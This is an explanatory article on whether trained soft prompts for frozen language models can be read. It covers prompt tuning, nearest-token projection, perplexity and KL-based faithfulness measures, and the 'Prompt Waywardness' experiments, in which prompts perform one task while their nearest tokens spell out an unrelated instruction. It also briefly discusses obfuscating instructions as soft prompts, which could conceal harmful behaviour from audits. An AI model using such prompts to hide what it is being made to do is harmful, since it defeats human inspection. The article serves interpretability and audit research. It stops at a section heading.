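# Can Trained Prompts Be Read? Faithfulness, Scrutability and the Cost in Task Performance

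## What are trainable prompts, and why try to read them?

A trainable prompt is a short piece of input that an optimisation procedure fits to a task while the language model's weights stay fixed. Placed in front of each new input, it makes the model perform the task, such as labelling a film review as favourable or hostile, or answering a question about a passage. Some trainable prompts consist of ordinary vocabulary items, and others are lists of numbers that match no word. Engineers like them because they take up little storage and one copy of a large model can serve many tasks, each with its own prompt. However, both kinds usually look like nonsense to people. Since about 2021, researchers have asked whether people can recover a plain-language account of what such prompts make the model do. More recently, they have also asked how much accuracy is lost when prompts are trained to be readable.

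### Tokens, embeddings and a frozen model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list (the vocabulary), and it outputs a probability for every token on that list. A prompt is text that a user supplies to make the useful answer the likely continuation. To classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin put it inside a longer string that ends where the verdict should come, then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Prompting does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Researchers call a model frozen when they keep its weights fixed and adapt something else.

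Neural networks compute with numbers, so the model first looks up each token in a table. The table has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is that token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers that is the same every time the token occurs. In the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, $d$ is 2,880. Every later step operates on vectors, whether or not they came from the table, so someone with direct access to the model's input can insert vectors that don't correspond to any token.

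### Prompt tuning, step by step

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) turn this into a training method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They first choose a length $L$ and create $L$ vectors of dimension $d$, either at random or by copying the embeddings of real tokens. For each training example, they look up the embeddings of the input text, place the $L$ new vectors in front of them and run the whole sequence through the model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so it is large when that probability is low and close to zero when it is near 1.

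Backpropagation, the standard way of working out how a small change to each number would change the loss, then gives a direction for improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning would move every weight in the model in that direction. Prompt tuning moves only the $L \times d$ numbers of the prompt. Lester and colleagues repeated the cycle 30,000 times per prompt, with 32 examples in each round. In one formula, the procedure looks for

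$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P\in\mathbb{R}^{L\times d}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid[P;E(x)])\big],$$

where $x$ is an input from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its correct answer, $E(x)$ the token embeddings of the input, $[P;E(x)]$ the two sequences joined end to end, and $\theta$ the frozen weights. Only $P$ varies. The result is a soft prompt. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe its vectors as pseudo embeddings, since they fill the slots where token embeddings normally go without having to correspond to any token. (A related method, prefix tuning, inserts trainable vectors at every layer of the network and not only at the input.)

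Trained prompts contain far fewer numbers than the models they are used with. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts of 256 vectors for the GPT-OSS model above, or $256 \times 2{,}880 = 737{,}280$ numbers, well under 0.01 per cent of the model's size. Prompts of that length can still capture most of what a model learned through reinforcement learning. At the short end, a five-vector prompt for the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 has 20,480 numbers.

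The performance of prompt tuning depends more on the size of the model than on the size of the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning on the smaller T5 models but matched it at 11 billion parameters, where even a single trained vector gave strong results. Prompt tuning also beat the few-shot text prompts (instructions plus a handful of worked examples) that GPT-3's developers had used on the same benchmark, although the two methods were tested on different models.

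### Trained prompts made of real tokens

A trainable prompt can also be discrete, meaning that it is a sequence of real tokens selected by a search procedure because it lowers the loss or raises accuracy. The search is awkward because a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^L$ prompts of length $L$, and it can't take a small step from one token towards another. Xiao and Zhu describe a common method in which a program scores a pool of candidates on held-out examples, discards the weak ones, generates variants of the rest and repeats the process. Other methods train a second network to propose prompts and reward it for the accuracy they achieve.

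Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one such method in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* and obtained the prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". With this prompt attached to film reviews, a small model classified 81% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The prompt consists entirely of English words but makes no sense as an instruction.

Much of the literature blurs the distinction in this example. Papers commonly divide prompts into "hard" ones, made of tokens, and "soft" ones, made of free vectors, and *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) describes hard prompts as human-readable. This is true of hand-written prompts, because people choose the words for their meaning. But a search procedure picks tokens for their effect on a score, so the resulting prompt may or may not make sense to a reader.

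Any prompt that a person could type, sensible or not, becomes a sequence of rows from the embedding table, so it is one point in the space that prompt tuning searches. The best soft prompt of a given length therefore does at least as well on the training data as the best string of the same length, provided that the optimiser finds it. But almost none of the points in that space correspond to a string.

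### Three measuring tools and four tasks

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding lies closest. This is nearest-token projection, which Patel and colleagues call unembedding. For a vector $p$ it returns

$$f_U(p)=\arg\min_{v\in V} D\big(E(v),p\big),$$

with $D$ some measure of distance. The choice of $D$ can change the answer. Euclidean distance is the straight-line gap, whereas cosine distance looks only at direction and ignores length. Take a two-dimensional vector $(3,1)$ and two tokens at $(1.5,0.5)$ and $(3,0)$: cosine distance selects the first, which points in exactly the same direction, and Euclidean distance selects the second, which is nearer. Whatever the measure, the projection always returns some token, however remote, so the mere fact that a soft prompt yields words is no evidence that the words belong to it. *Prompt Obfuscation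 for Large Language Models* (2024) puts the limitation in terms of the lookup table: a vector that is not in the table has no exact conversion back to a token.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. For tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})\Big),$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and the second, once the first is in place, 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, the square root of that is 0.05, and the perplexity is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose gets low values and random strings get high ones, which is why researchers use perplexity as a stand-in for readability. It is always relative to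 the model that does the scoring, and it applies only to tokens, so a soft prompt needs projecting before anyone can score it.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i}P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $Q$ gives low probability to outcomes that $P$ makes likely. If $P$ splits its probability 90 to 10 between "positive" and "negative" and $Q$ splits it evenly, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two gives about 0.51, so the order matters. In work on prompts, the distributions are usually next-token probabilities. To compare a soft prompt with a sentence that supposedly expresses it, one can run the model with each and measure the divergence between the predictions. This picks up differences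 that accuracy misses, since two prompts may lead to the same answers with very different confidence.

Four simple classification datasets with short answers recur in the experiments. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model must mark as positive or negative. In AG News the model must identify the topic of a news item, and in TREC the type of a question, such as whether its answer is a person or a place. In BoolQ the model gets a passage and must answer a yes-or-no question about it. Any competent speaker could write a one-line instruction for each of these tasks, so they are convenient for testing whether a trained prompt resembles such an instruction. They are less informative about tasks where nobody knows what the right instruction would be.

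### Why people want to read them

The most practical reason to read trained prompts comes from those harder tasks. Patel and colleagues point out that soft prompts outperform prompts written by hand, so people might learn to write better prompts from one they could read. A readable prompt could also be reused across models. Zhang and colleagues note that soft prompts must be trained again for each new model, whereas a sentence can be given to any model.

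Another reason is to find out what the training extracted from the data. Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, describe a soft prompt as condensing evidence from a dataset of thousands or even millions of examples. At the time, a text prompt seldom had room for more than 50, though that limit has since loosened considerably. If the vectors summarize the dataset, it would be useful to know whether they encode the task itself or an accidental regularity in the examples that predicts the labels. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, start from the similar idea that the trained numbers encode a hidden procedure, and that one might train a model to translate it into English.

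Another reason to read trained prompts is to audit them. A soft prompt is a small file that one party can train and another can attach to a model, and Zhang and colleagues envisage libraries of them, with prompts from different sources joined together when used. They also warn that freezing the underlying model does not guarantee that it keeps its safety properties once a prompt is attached. A recipient can test a prompt on examples, but the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so reading the prompt would be better. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* instead proposes converting an operator's confidential instructions into a soft prompt to preserve their function while making their wording nearly impossible to recover. The method is meant to protect intellectual property, but it would conceal a harmful instruction just as well.

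### Why the hope is natural, and why it may mislead

We might expect soft prompts to be readable because their vectors have the same dimension as token embeddings, enter the model at the same place and act on the frozen network by the same route as any preceding text. Lester and colleagues used this reasoning when they initialised some of their prompts with the embeddings of real words. Some soft prompts even have a known meaning, because they were made from written text. Xiao and Zhu describe a technique that compresses a long context into a few vectors by minimising the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the full text and its predictions with the vectors alone.

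A prompt trained on labelled examples lies in the same space as the model's tokens, but this may do little to make it readable. The model's original training used only the points in the space that are tokens, so nothing taught it to treat the points in between as blends of neighbouring words. Patel and colleagues conjecture that small movements between tokens have large and irregular effects on the model's behaviour. They add that tens of thousands of tokens in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions leave most locations far from any word. Trained prompts seem to end up in such locations, since *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that they occupy separate regions of the space from prompts made of tokens.

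By a rough count, projecting a trained vector onto a single token could throw away a lot of information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, while a vector of 2,880 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 46,080 bits. Training surely uses only a fraction of that capacity, but even a small fraction would be more than one token can hold.

Patel and colleagues suggest that current soft prompts have more in common with a constrained form of fine-tuning than with prompting. On that view, the 737,280 numbers are extra weights at the input, and nobody expects a model's weights to read as English. The training objective is compatible with either view. It has a term for getting the answer right but none for staying near words or forming a sentence, so any legibility would be a by-product.

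## What would make a trained prompt interpretable?

Ordinary prompt tuning does nothing to encourage legibility, so researchers need a way to tell whether a given prompt is legible. Patel and colleagues propose two criteria. A trained prompt is faithful if the text read from it reflects what the prompt does, and it is scrutable if a person can understand that text. They want both because a clear sentence is useless if the conclusions people draw from it don't hold for the prompt it came from. Their formulas assume that the text comes from nearest-token projection, which maps each vector $p_i$ of a soft prompt $P$ to a token $t_i=f_U(p_i)$.

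### The formulas

Patel and colleagues concede that the spirit of faithfulness is hard to define, and they offer three stand-ins for it. In all three, a lower number means a more faithful prompt. The distance differential is the average squared distance between the vectors and the tokens that replace them:

$$\Delta_{D}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\min_{v\in V}D\big(E(v),p_i\big)^2 .$$

The output differential compares the model's outputs under the soft prompt with its outputs under the projected text. Before a language model arrives at probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Write $\ell_{k,j}$ for the logit of token $j$ at output position $k$ with the soft prompt in place, $\ell'_{k,j}$ for the same logit with the projected text, and $m$ for the number of output positions. Then

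$$\Delta_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\big(\ell_{k,j}-\ell'_{k,j}\big)^2 .$$

A looser version checks only whether the most probable token stays the same. The performance differential is simpler still. If $A$ is the model's score on the task, such as its accuracy, then

$$\Delta_{\text{perf}}=\big|A(P)-A(t_1,\dots,t_L)\big| .$$

Patel and colleagues measure scrutability as the perplexity of the projected text, $\mathrm{PPL}(t_1,\dots,t_L)$, under GPT2-XL, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models.

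Earlier work enforced readability with grammatical rules or fill-in-the-blank templates. Patel and colleagues avoid these because they restrict which prompts training can find, and because distance from a grammar is hard to express in a form that gradient-based training can use. They use perplexity instead, which can be included directly in the training objective. To compute it, they chose a model larger than the ones they were prompting, because they expected its scores to track human ratings more closely.

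A small example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose a vocabulary contains only "good", with embedding $(1,0)$, and "film", with embedding $(0,1)$, and that training produces the vectors $(0.8,0.3)$ and $(0.2,0.9)$. The squared distance from $(0.8,0.3)$ is $0.2^2+0.3^2=0.13$ to "good" and 1.13 to "film", so this vector projects to "good". The other vector projects to "film", at a squared distance of $0.2^2+0.1^2=0.05$. The distance differential is the average of 0.13 and 0.05, or 0.09, which is small compared with the squared distance of 2 between the two words. Suppose also that the model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly with the vectors but only 55% with the words "good film". The performance differential is then 0.35. If guessing gets 50%, the vectors add 40 percentage points and the words add only 5. The prompt therefore seems interpretable by distance but not by performance.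 Patel and colleagues give neither a threshold for these numbers nor a rule for choosing between them.

### Faithful or not, scrutable or not

A hand-written instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" is both faithful and scrutable, but a prompt can meet either criterion without the other. For example, the film-review prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" is faithful, because its tokens are exactly what the model receives, but it is not scrutable.

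The opposite case is a soft prompt that makes a model classify film reviews while its nearest tokens spell out a clear instruction for a different task. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained such prompts in *Prompt Waywardness*. Ordinary soft prompts tend to meet neither criterion. Patel and colleagues trained one on BoolQ that projects to a jumble of Romanian words, fragments and repeated yeses, and they report that projected text loses all the benefit of the vectors.

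Scrutable but unfaithful text is the most dangerous of these, because the reader has no reason to distrust it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn about a similar problem with explanations of language-processing systems. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

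The two pairs of terms don't match exactly. Scrutability is weaker than plausibility. Anyone can understand "Translate the text into French", but nobody who had watched a prompt classify film reviews would accept that instruction as an explanation of what the prompt does. Faithfulness in Patel and colleagues' sense is also weaker than in Jacovi and Goldberg's, since all three formulas compare only inputs or outputs, not the computation in between. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers often get around this by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful for prompts, because two instructions can lead to the same answers through different reasoning.

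Some of Jacovi and Goldberg's advice applies directly to trained prompts. They argue that people should not rate how faithful an explanation is, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also advise against tests that rely on correct answers supplied by people, since we should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Finally, they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail in some cases.

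### Where the faithfulness measures fail

Distance is the easiest of the three measures to compute and the least informative, because it is calculated without running the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a prompt for GPT-OSS to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, starting from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. After training, the vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with those embeddings, or a cosine distance of about 0.001. Yet the starting tokens had closed only 2% of the gap in KL divergence between the original model and the reinforcement-trained one, while the trained vectors closed 86.8%. Cosine distance ignores length, so training may have worked partly by lengthening or shortening the vectors. Even so, a reader who relied on cosine distance would have judged the prompt almost perfectly faithful to its random starting tokens.

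Because the distance differential is an average, it can also be low when one vector is far from every token. If 99 of a prompt's 100 vectors match tokens exactly and the last is at a squared distance of 9 from its nearest token, the distance differential is 0.09, the same as in the "good film" example, even though all of the prompt's effect could come from that one vector.

The output differential is better in principle, since it depends on what the model does. But the formula compares logits, and logits carry information that has no effect on the output. The model converts them to probabilities by

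$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_{i} e^{\ell_i}},$$

so adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$ and changes nothing. Logits of 2 and 0 for "positive" and "negative" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 5 and 3. If every other logit also rises by 3, the output differential is 9, although the model behaves identically in both cases.

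The formula can also give a tiny differential when the model's answer has changed completely. Suppose that only "positive" and "negative", in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, have any real chance of coming next, and that the projected text swaps their logits from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2. This reverses the model's answer, but the squared differences add up to 8, and dividing by 50,000 gives a differential of only 0.00016.

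KL divergence avoids both errors. For small changes in the logits, it is roughly half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability (Felicio, 2026, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*). A constant shift has no variance, and improbable tokens carry almost no weight. In the swapped example, the KL divergence is about 1.52, which is large.

KL divergence doesn't convert consistently into a number of changed answers. Felicio compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of them and counted how often the most probable token changed. This rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The conversion from KL divergence to changed tokens varied fourfold across models and texts. Most of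 these copies differed from the original much less than a soft prompt is likely to differ from its projection, so the exact ratio may not hold for soft prompts. But total variation seems better for estimating how many answers would change if words replaced the vectors.

The performance differential has a different weakness, because two prompts can reach the same accuracy by getting different questions right. Suppose a soft prompt and its projected text each lead to 90 correct answers on 100 film reviews, with no mistakes in common. The differential is zero, but the answers disagree on 20 reviews. If both had an accuracy of 50%, they could disagree on all 100.

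*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in compressed language models. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which measure how closely one system mimics another. Faithfulness calls for a distance metric, but the performance differential only compares two capability scores. The differential also depends on which answers are correct, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. A text that reproduces the soft prompt's mistakes is a better account of it than a text that gets the same score with different mistakes.

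The performance differential also needs a baseline. If a model classifies 88% of reviews correctly without a prompt and 90% with the soft prompt, any string that doesn't lower its accuracy will come within two points of the soft prompt.

### Why every discrete prompt counts as faithful

All three differentials are zero for a prompt made of real tokens, because projecting a token's embedding returns the same token. Patel and colleagues take this as a reason to search among discrete prompts, which are already faithful and only need to be made scrutable.

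This is partly right, because the prompt is already text, so no meaning can be lost in translating it, and anyone can type it into the model and see the same behaviour. But "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" has a perfect score on all three measures, and no reader could tell from it that the model will classify film reviews. The formulas establish only that the text and the prompt are the same input to the model. People read a prompt to learn what it does, and a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the words, taken in their ordinary sense, describe that. Jacovi and Goldberg make the related point that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, the claim still needs testing.

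They also describe a test that would catch the problem, forward simulation, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. People see an input and the explanation but not the model, and try to predict the model's output. They don't rate the explanation, so the test is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgements of faithfulness. For a trained prompt, one could show people the text and a few film reviews and ask what the model will answer, though with the "Widget" prompt they would have to guess.

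### What perplexity leaves out

Predictable text is not always understandable. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a smaller GPT-2 model to compute perplexity for 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Since all the passages were well written, a reliable measure of quality should have given them similar scores. But the scores of passages shorter than 25 tokens varied widely, mostly between 100 and 1,000, while longer passages generally scored lower. Deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. Trained prompts are often just five to 20 tokens long and may have no punctuation, so they are the kind of text for which perplexity is least stable.

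Repetition distorts the scores even more. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last token of each passage 12 times, perplexity rose in only 0.36% of cases, although the change made every passage worse. A procedure that rewards low perplexity can exploit this. When Patel and colleagues trained a prompt for low perplexity alone, the result began "Options Info Info Info". A stronger scoring model doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports perplexities from the much newer Llama 3.1 that did not match the coherence of generated text, apparently for the same reason. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found a similar problem in program code, where a snippet's overall perplexity did not reliably indicate how well people understood it.

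One alternative is to ask a language model how easy a text is to read. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that such ratings agree with human judgements better than the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, the most popular traditional readability formula. Flesch–Kincaid relies on the length of words and sentences, so it is easy to improve on. The result for ordinary prose may not carry over to five-word strings, though a model that follows instructions would at least be unlikely to rate "Info Info Info" as good English.

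Even a perfect measure of fluency would not show whether a text is about the right thing. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, measured the two separately. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and tried to recover the instruction from the numbers alone. They scored fluency on a scale related to the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. The model's generic default instruction scored 2.53, better than the real instruction's 2.80. But the model named the animal as its favourite in only 5% of answers with the generic instruction, compared with 98% with the real one.

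### Is relevance a missing third criterion?

A prompt can meet both of Patel and colleagues' criteria without explaining the model's behaviour. Suppose that, after training, the string "The weather is lovely today" makes a model classify film reviews. The string is faithful by all three formulas because it is discrete, and scrutable because it is fluent, but it has no apparent connection to the task. Patel and colleagues noticed something similar in their experiments, where prompts with lower perplexity remained largely unconnected to the task. They suggest that perplexity may be a flawed substitute for scrutability, or that soft prompts may have no meaningful interpretation as prompts.

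Requiring the text to be relevant to the task may not make it faithful, because researchers usually judge relevance against a description of what the dataset was supposed to teach, and the prompt may have learned something else. Suppose a prompt is trained on reviews in which the word "sequel" nearly always goes with a negative label. A faithful account of it might be "answer negative if the text mentions a sequel", which would score badly against the official description. "Decide whether the review is positive or negative" would score well but hide the shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers supplied by people because the test then begins to reward what people expect the model to do. The example is plausible, since Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, found words linked to such shortcuts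 in descriptions generated from soft prompts.

A better requirement is that the text be relevant to the prompt's behaviour. Someone who reads the words in their ordinary sense should be able to predict what the model will do, including where it will go wrong. Faithfulness arguably should have meant this from the start, and forward simulation would test it. On this view, the weather example exposes a fault in the formulas for faithfulness, which treat the text as an input to the model instead of a statement to a reader. Correcting that fault would make a third criterion unnecessary.

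### Other ways to keep score

Other researchers have used measures that avoid some of these faults. Many of these measures use verbalisations, in which a language model describes a soft prompt in natural language. A verbalisation can be any length and its words do not correspond one-to-one with the prompt's vectors, so the distance differential does not apply to it.

Khashabi and colleagues choose a target text in advance and measure its token overlap with the projected prompt, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of projected tokens that appear in the target) with recall (the share of target tokens that appear in the projection). A high score means that the projection matches the target, which in their experiments was deliberately unrelated to the task.

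For classification tasks, Ramati and colleagues measure the fraction of possible labels that a description names. If a description of a sentiment prompt includes "positive" but leaves out "negative", it scores 0.5. This rewards long lists, so Kongsomjit and colleagues add an F1 score. One of their descriptions of an AG News prompt names all four topics along with six irrelevant words, which gives it a recall of 1.0 but an F1 of 0.57.

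Both groups also compare descriptions with reference texts. Ramati and colleagues wrote a reference description of each task, had ChatGPT paraphrase it, and recorded the best word overlap with any of the eight to ten versions. Kongsomjit and colleagues measure the longest sequence of words that the description and the reference share in the same order. They also use a similarity score from a model that turns sentences into vectors, which can credit a paraphrase. They acknowledge that their references state what each task is, not how the soft prompt solves it, so a description can score well without explaining the method.

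Another approach is to use the description as a prompt and measure the model's performance. Kongsomjit and colleagues do this, as does *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which scores a description by how much of the soft prompt's performance it recovers. A good result shows that the text contains useful information, but not that the information came from the soft prompt. In the second paper, nearly all of the description's score came from the general recipe for writing it. A bad result doesn't show that the description is inaccurate, because, as Ramati and colleagues point out, an accurate description may fail as a prompt if it doesn't get the model to answer with the exact labels.

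Zhang and colleagues measure the share of a KL gap that a prompt closes. Let $T$ be the model whose behaviour they want to match, $S$ the frozen model with no added prompt, and $A$ the frozen model with the prompt or instruction under test. The share, as a percentage, is

$$G(A)=100\left(1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,A)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,S)}\right).$$

The score is 0 if the text changes nothing, 100 if it reproduces the target's predictions exactly, and negative if it makes the match worse. In their work, $T$ is a model trained by reinforcement learning. To test whether a description is faithful to a soft prompt, one would let $T$ be the frozen model with that soft prompt attached. The formula then has a built-in baseline, which the performance differential lacks, and can be computed without correct answers.

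Finally, Kongsomjit and colleagues give their descriptions to a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Ordinary instructions usually work on many models, but a string that exploits one model's quirks should fail on another.

| Measure | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | Whether the projected tokens match a chosen text | Whether that text has anything to do with the prompt's effect |
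| Class labels named | Whether a description identifies the possible answers | How the prompt makes the model choose between them |
| Overlap with reference descriptions | Whether a description resembles the official account of the task | Shortcuts that the prompt learned from the data |
| Performance when used as a prompt | Whether the text is enough to get the task done | Whether the soft prompt works in the same way |
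| Share of a KL gap closed | How much of the change in the model's predictions the text reproduces | Whether a person can understand the text |
| Transfer to another model | Whether the text works as ordinary language | Whether it describes the original prompt |

These measures test different things, so a good result on one is weak evidence about another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty across research on explanations, where tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. The choice of measure matters most for prompts whose task nobody can yet put into words. Researchers have no reference description for such a prompt, and perhaps no list of labels, but they can still measure how much of the prompt's effect on the model's predictions a proposed description reproduces.

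## Do the nearest words to a soft prompt show what it does?

Nearest-token projection needs only the embedding table, so researchers tried it on soft prompts before more elaborate methods. If it worked, anyone could check an unfamiliar prompt in seconds. Early results looked mildly encouraging because trained vectors had sensible words near them.

### Related words, but no sentences

Lester and colleagues looked up the five vocabulary tokens closest to each trained vector by cosine distance. The five were usually related. One vector's neighbours were all forms of "technology", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space had no such clusters, and Lester and colleagues took this as a sign that prompt tuning learns something like words.

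That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because many of their prompts started as copies of real token embeddings. Related words surround any real word in embedding space, so a vector that started at "technology" and hardly moved would have the same neighbours as one that training had moved there from elsewhere.

Lester and colleagues' finding about class labels, the words the model has to output (such as "positive" and "negative"), is harder to dismiss. When a vector started at a label, that label was often still among its nearest neighbours after training, which could again be left over from the starting point. But labels also appeared near vectors that had started at random positions, often near several of them at once. They suggest that the model learns to store the possible answers in the prompt for reference.

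Lester and colleagues also found that the words "science", "technology" and "engineering" were often among the nearest neighbours of prompts trained on BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science. The prompt may therefore prime the model for a subject, though they say this needs more investigation. A reader couldn't work out the task from those words, because it is to answer yes-or-no questions about passages on any topic. The nearest tokens also made little sense when read in order. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same neighbours, either because the prompt had more capacity than it needed or because it was hard to tie information to particular positions during training.

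### A prompt that does one task and spells out another

Lester and colleagues found some task-related words, but they did not test whether the words near a prompt limit what the prompt can do. Khashabi and colleagues suspected that they hardly limit it at all, and called this the waywardness hypothesis. Take any text of $L$ tokens, $t_1,\dots,t_L$, even one that is irrelevant to the task or contradicts it. Let $P^\star$ be the best soft prompt of that length and $\ell$ the loss on the task. The hypothesis is that there is a soft prompt $\tilde P$, made of vectors $\tilde p_1,\dots,\tilde p_L$, for which

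$$\big|\ell(\tilde P;\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}})-\ell(P^\star;\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}})\big|<\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad f_U(\tilde p_i)=t_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

In words, $\tilde P$ does the task almost as well as the best prompt, and its nearest tokens spell out the chosen text. The permitted gap $\Delta$ should be small, but it can depend on the model, the dataset and the length of the prompt.

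To look for such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a distance term to the usual training loss:

$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P;\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})+\gamma\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|p_i-E(t_i)\big\|^2 .$$

The new term is the average squared distance between the prompt's vectors and the embeddings of the chosen text. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary prompt tuning. With a very large $\gamma$, the vectors stay very close to the text's embeddings, and the prompt is no better at the task than the text would be. Khashabi and colleagues found that $\gamma=0.01$ was a reasonable compromise for every dataset and text.

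They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The datasets were SST-2, AG News, TREC, SST-5, which grades film reviews on a five-point scale, and Subj, which separates subjective from objective sentences. For each text and dataset, they trained one prompt with the distance term and one without it. Both prompts had the same length and started from the embeddings of the target text. Each result is an average over three runs.

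| Dataset | Accuracy without the distance term | Accuracy with it | Relative loss | Token overlap with the irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AG News | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% generally means that one word is wrong and the meaning is unchanged. TREC is the outlier, with the lowest overlap and the largest loss. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective prompts for it may be hard to learn.

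A soft prompt's nearest tokens can describe a task unrelated to the one it performs. One prompt sorts news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest tokens are, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another grades film reviews, but its nearest tokens are a line of computer code that keeps a number between a minimum and a maximum.

The mismatched words in these examples suggest that training pulls prompts slightly towards task-related words. When the film-review prompt differed from the code by one token, that token was "terrible", and accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. "Terrible" also replaced a word in a prompt that projected to a sentence about sheep, where accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. This resembles the class labels that Lester and colleagues found. But other mismatched words were "Messi" and "GoPro", and a small penalty is evidently enough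 to cancel the pull.

How closely the projection matched the text depended on the prompt's length. With four vectors, the overlap on AG News stayed below 60%. With about 14 or more, the match was almost perfect, with little loss of accuracy. The hypothesis covers prompts of every length, but these results support it for instructions of ordinary length and not for very short ones.

The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), between 0.5% and 0.7% for the two middle sizes, and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). If the trend continued, projection would be even less reliable for today's much larger models. But four sizes of one model on one dataset are weak evidence for that.

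### True descriptions do no better

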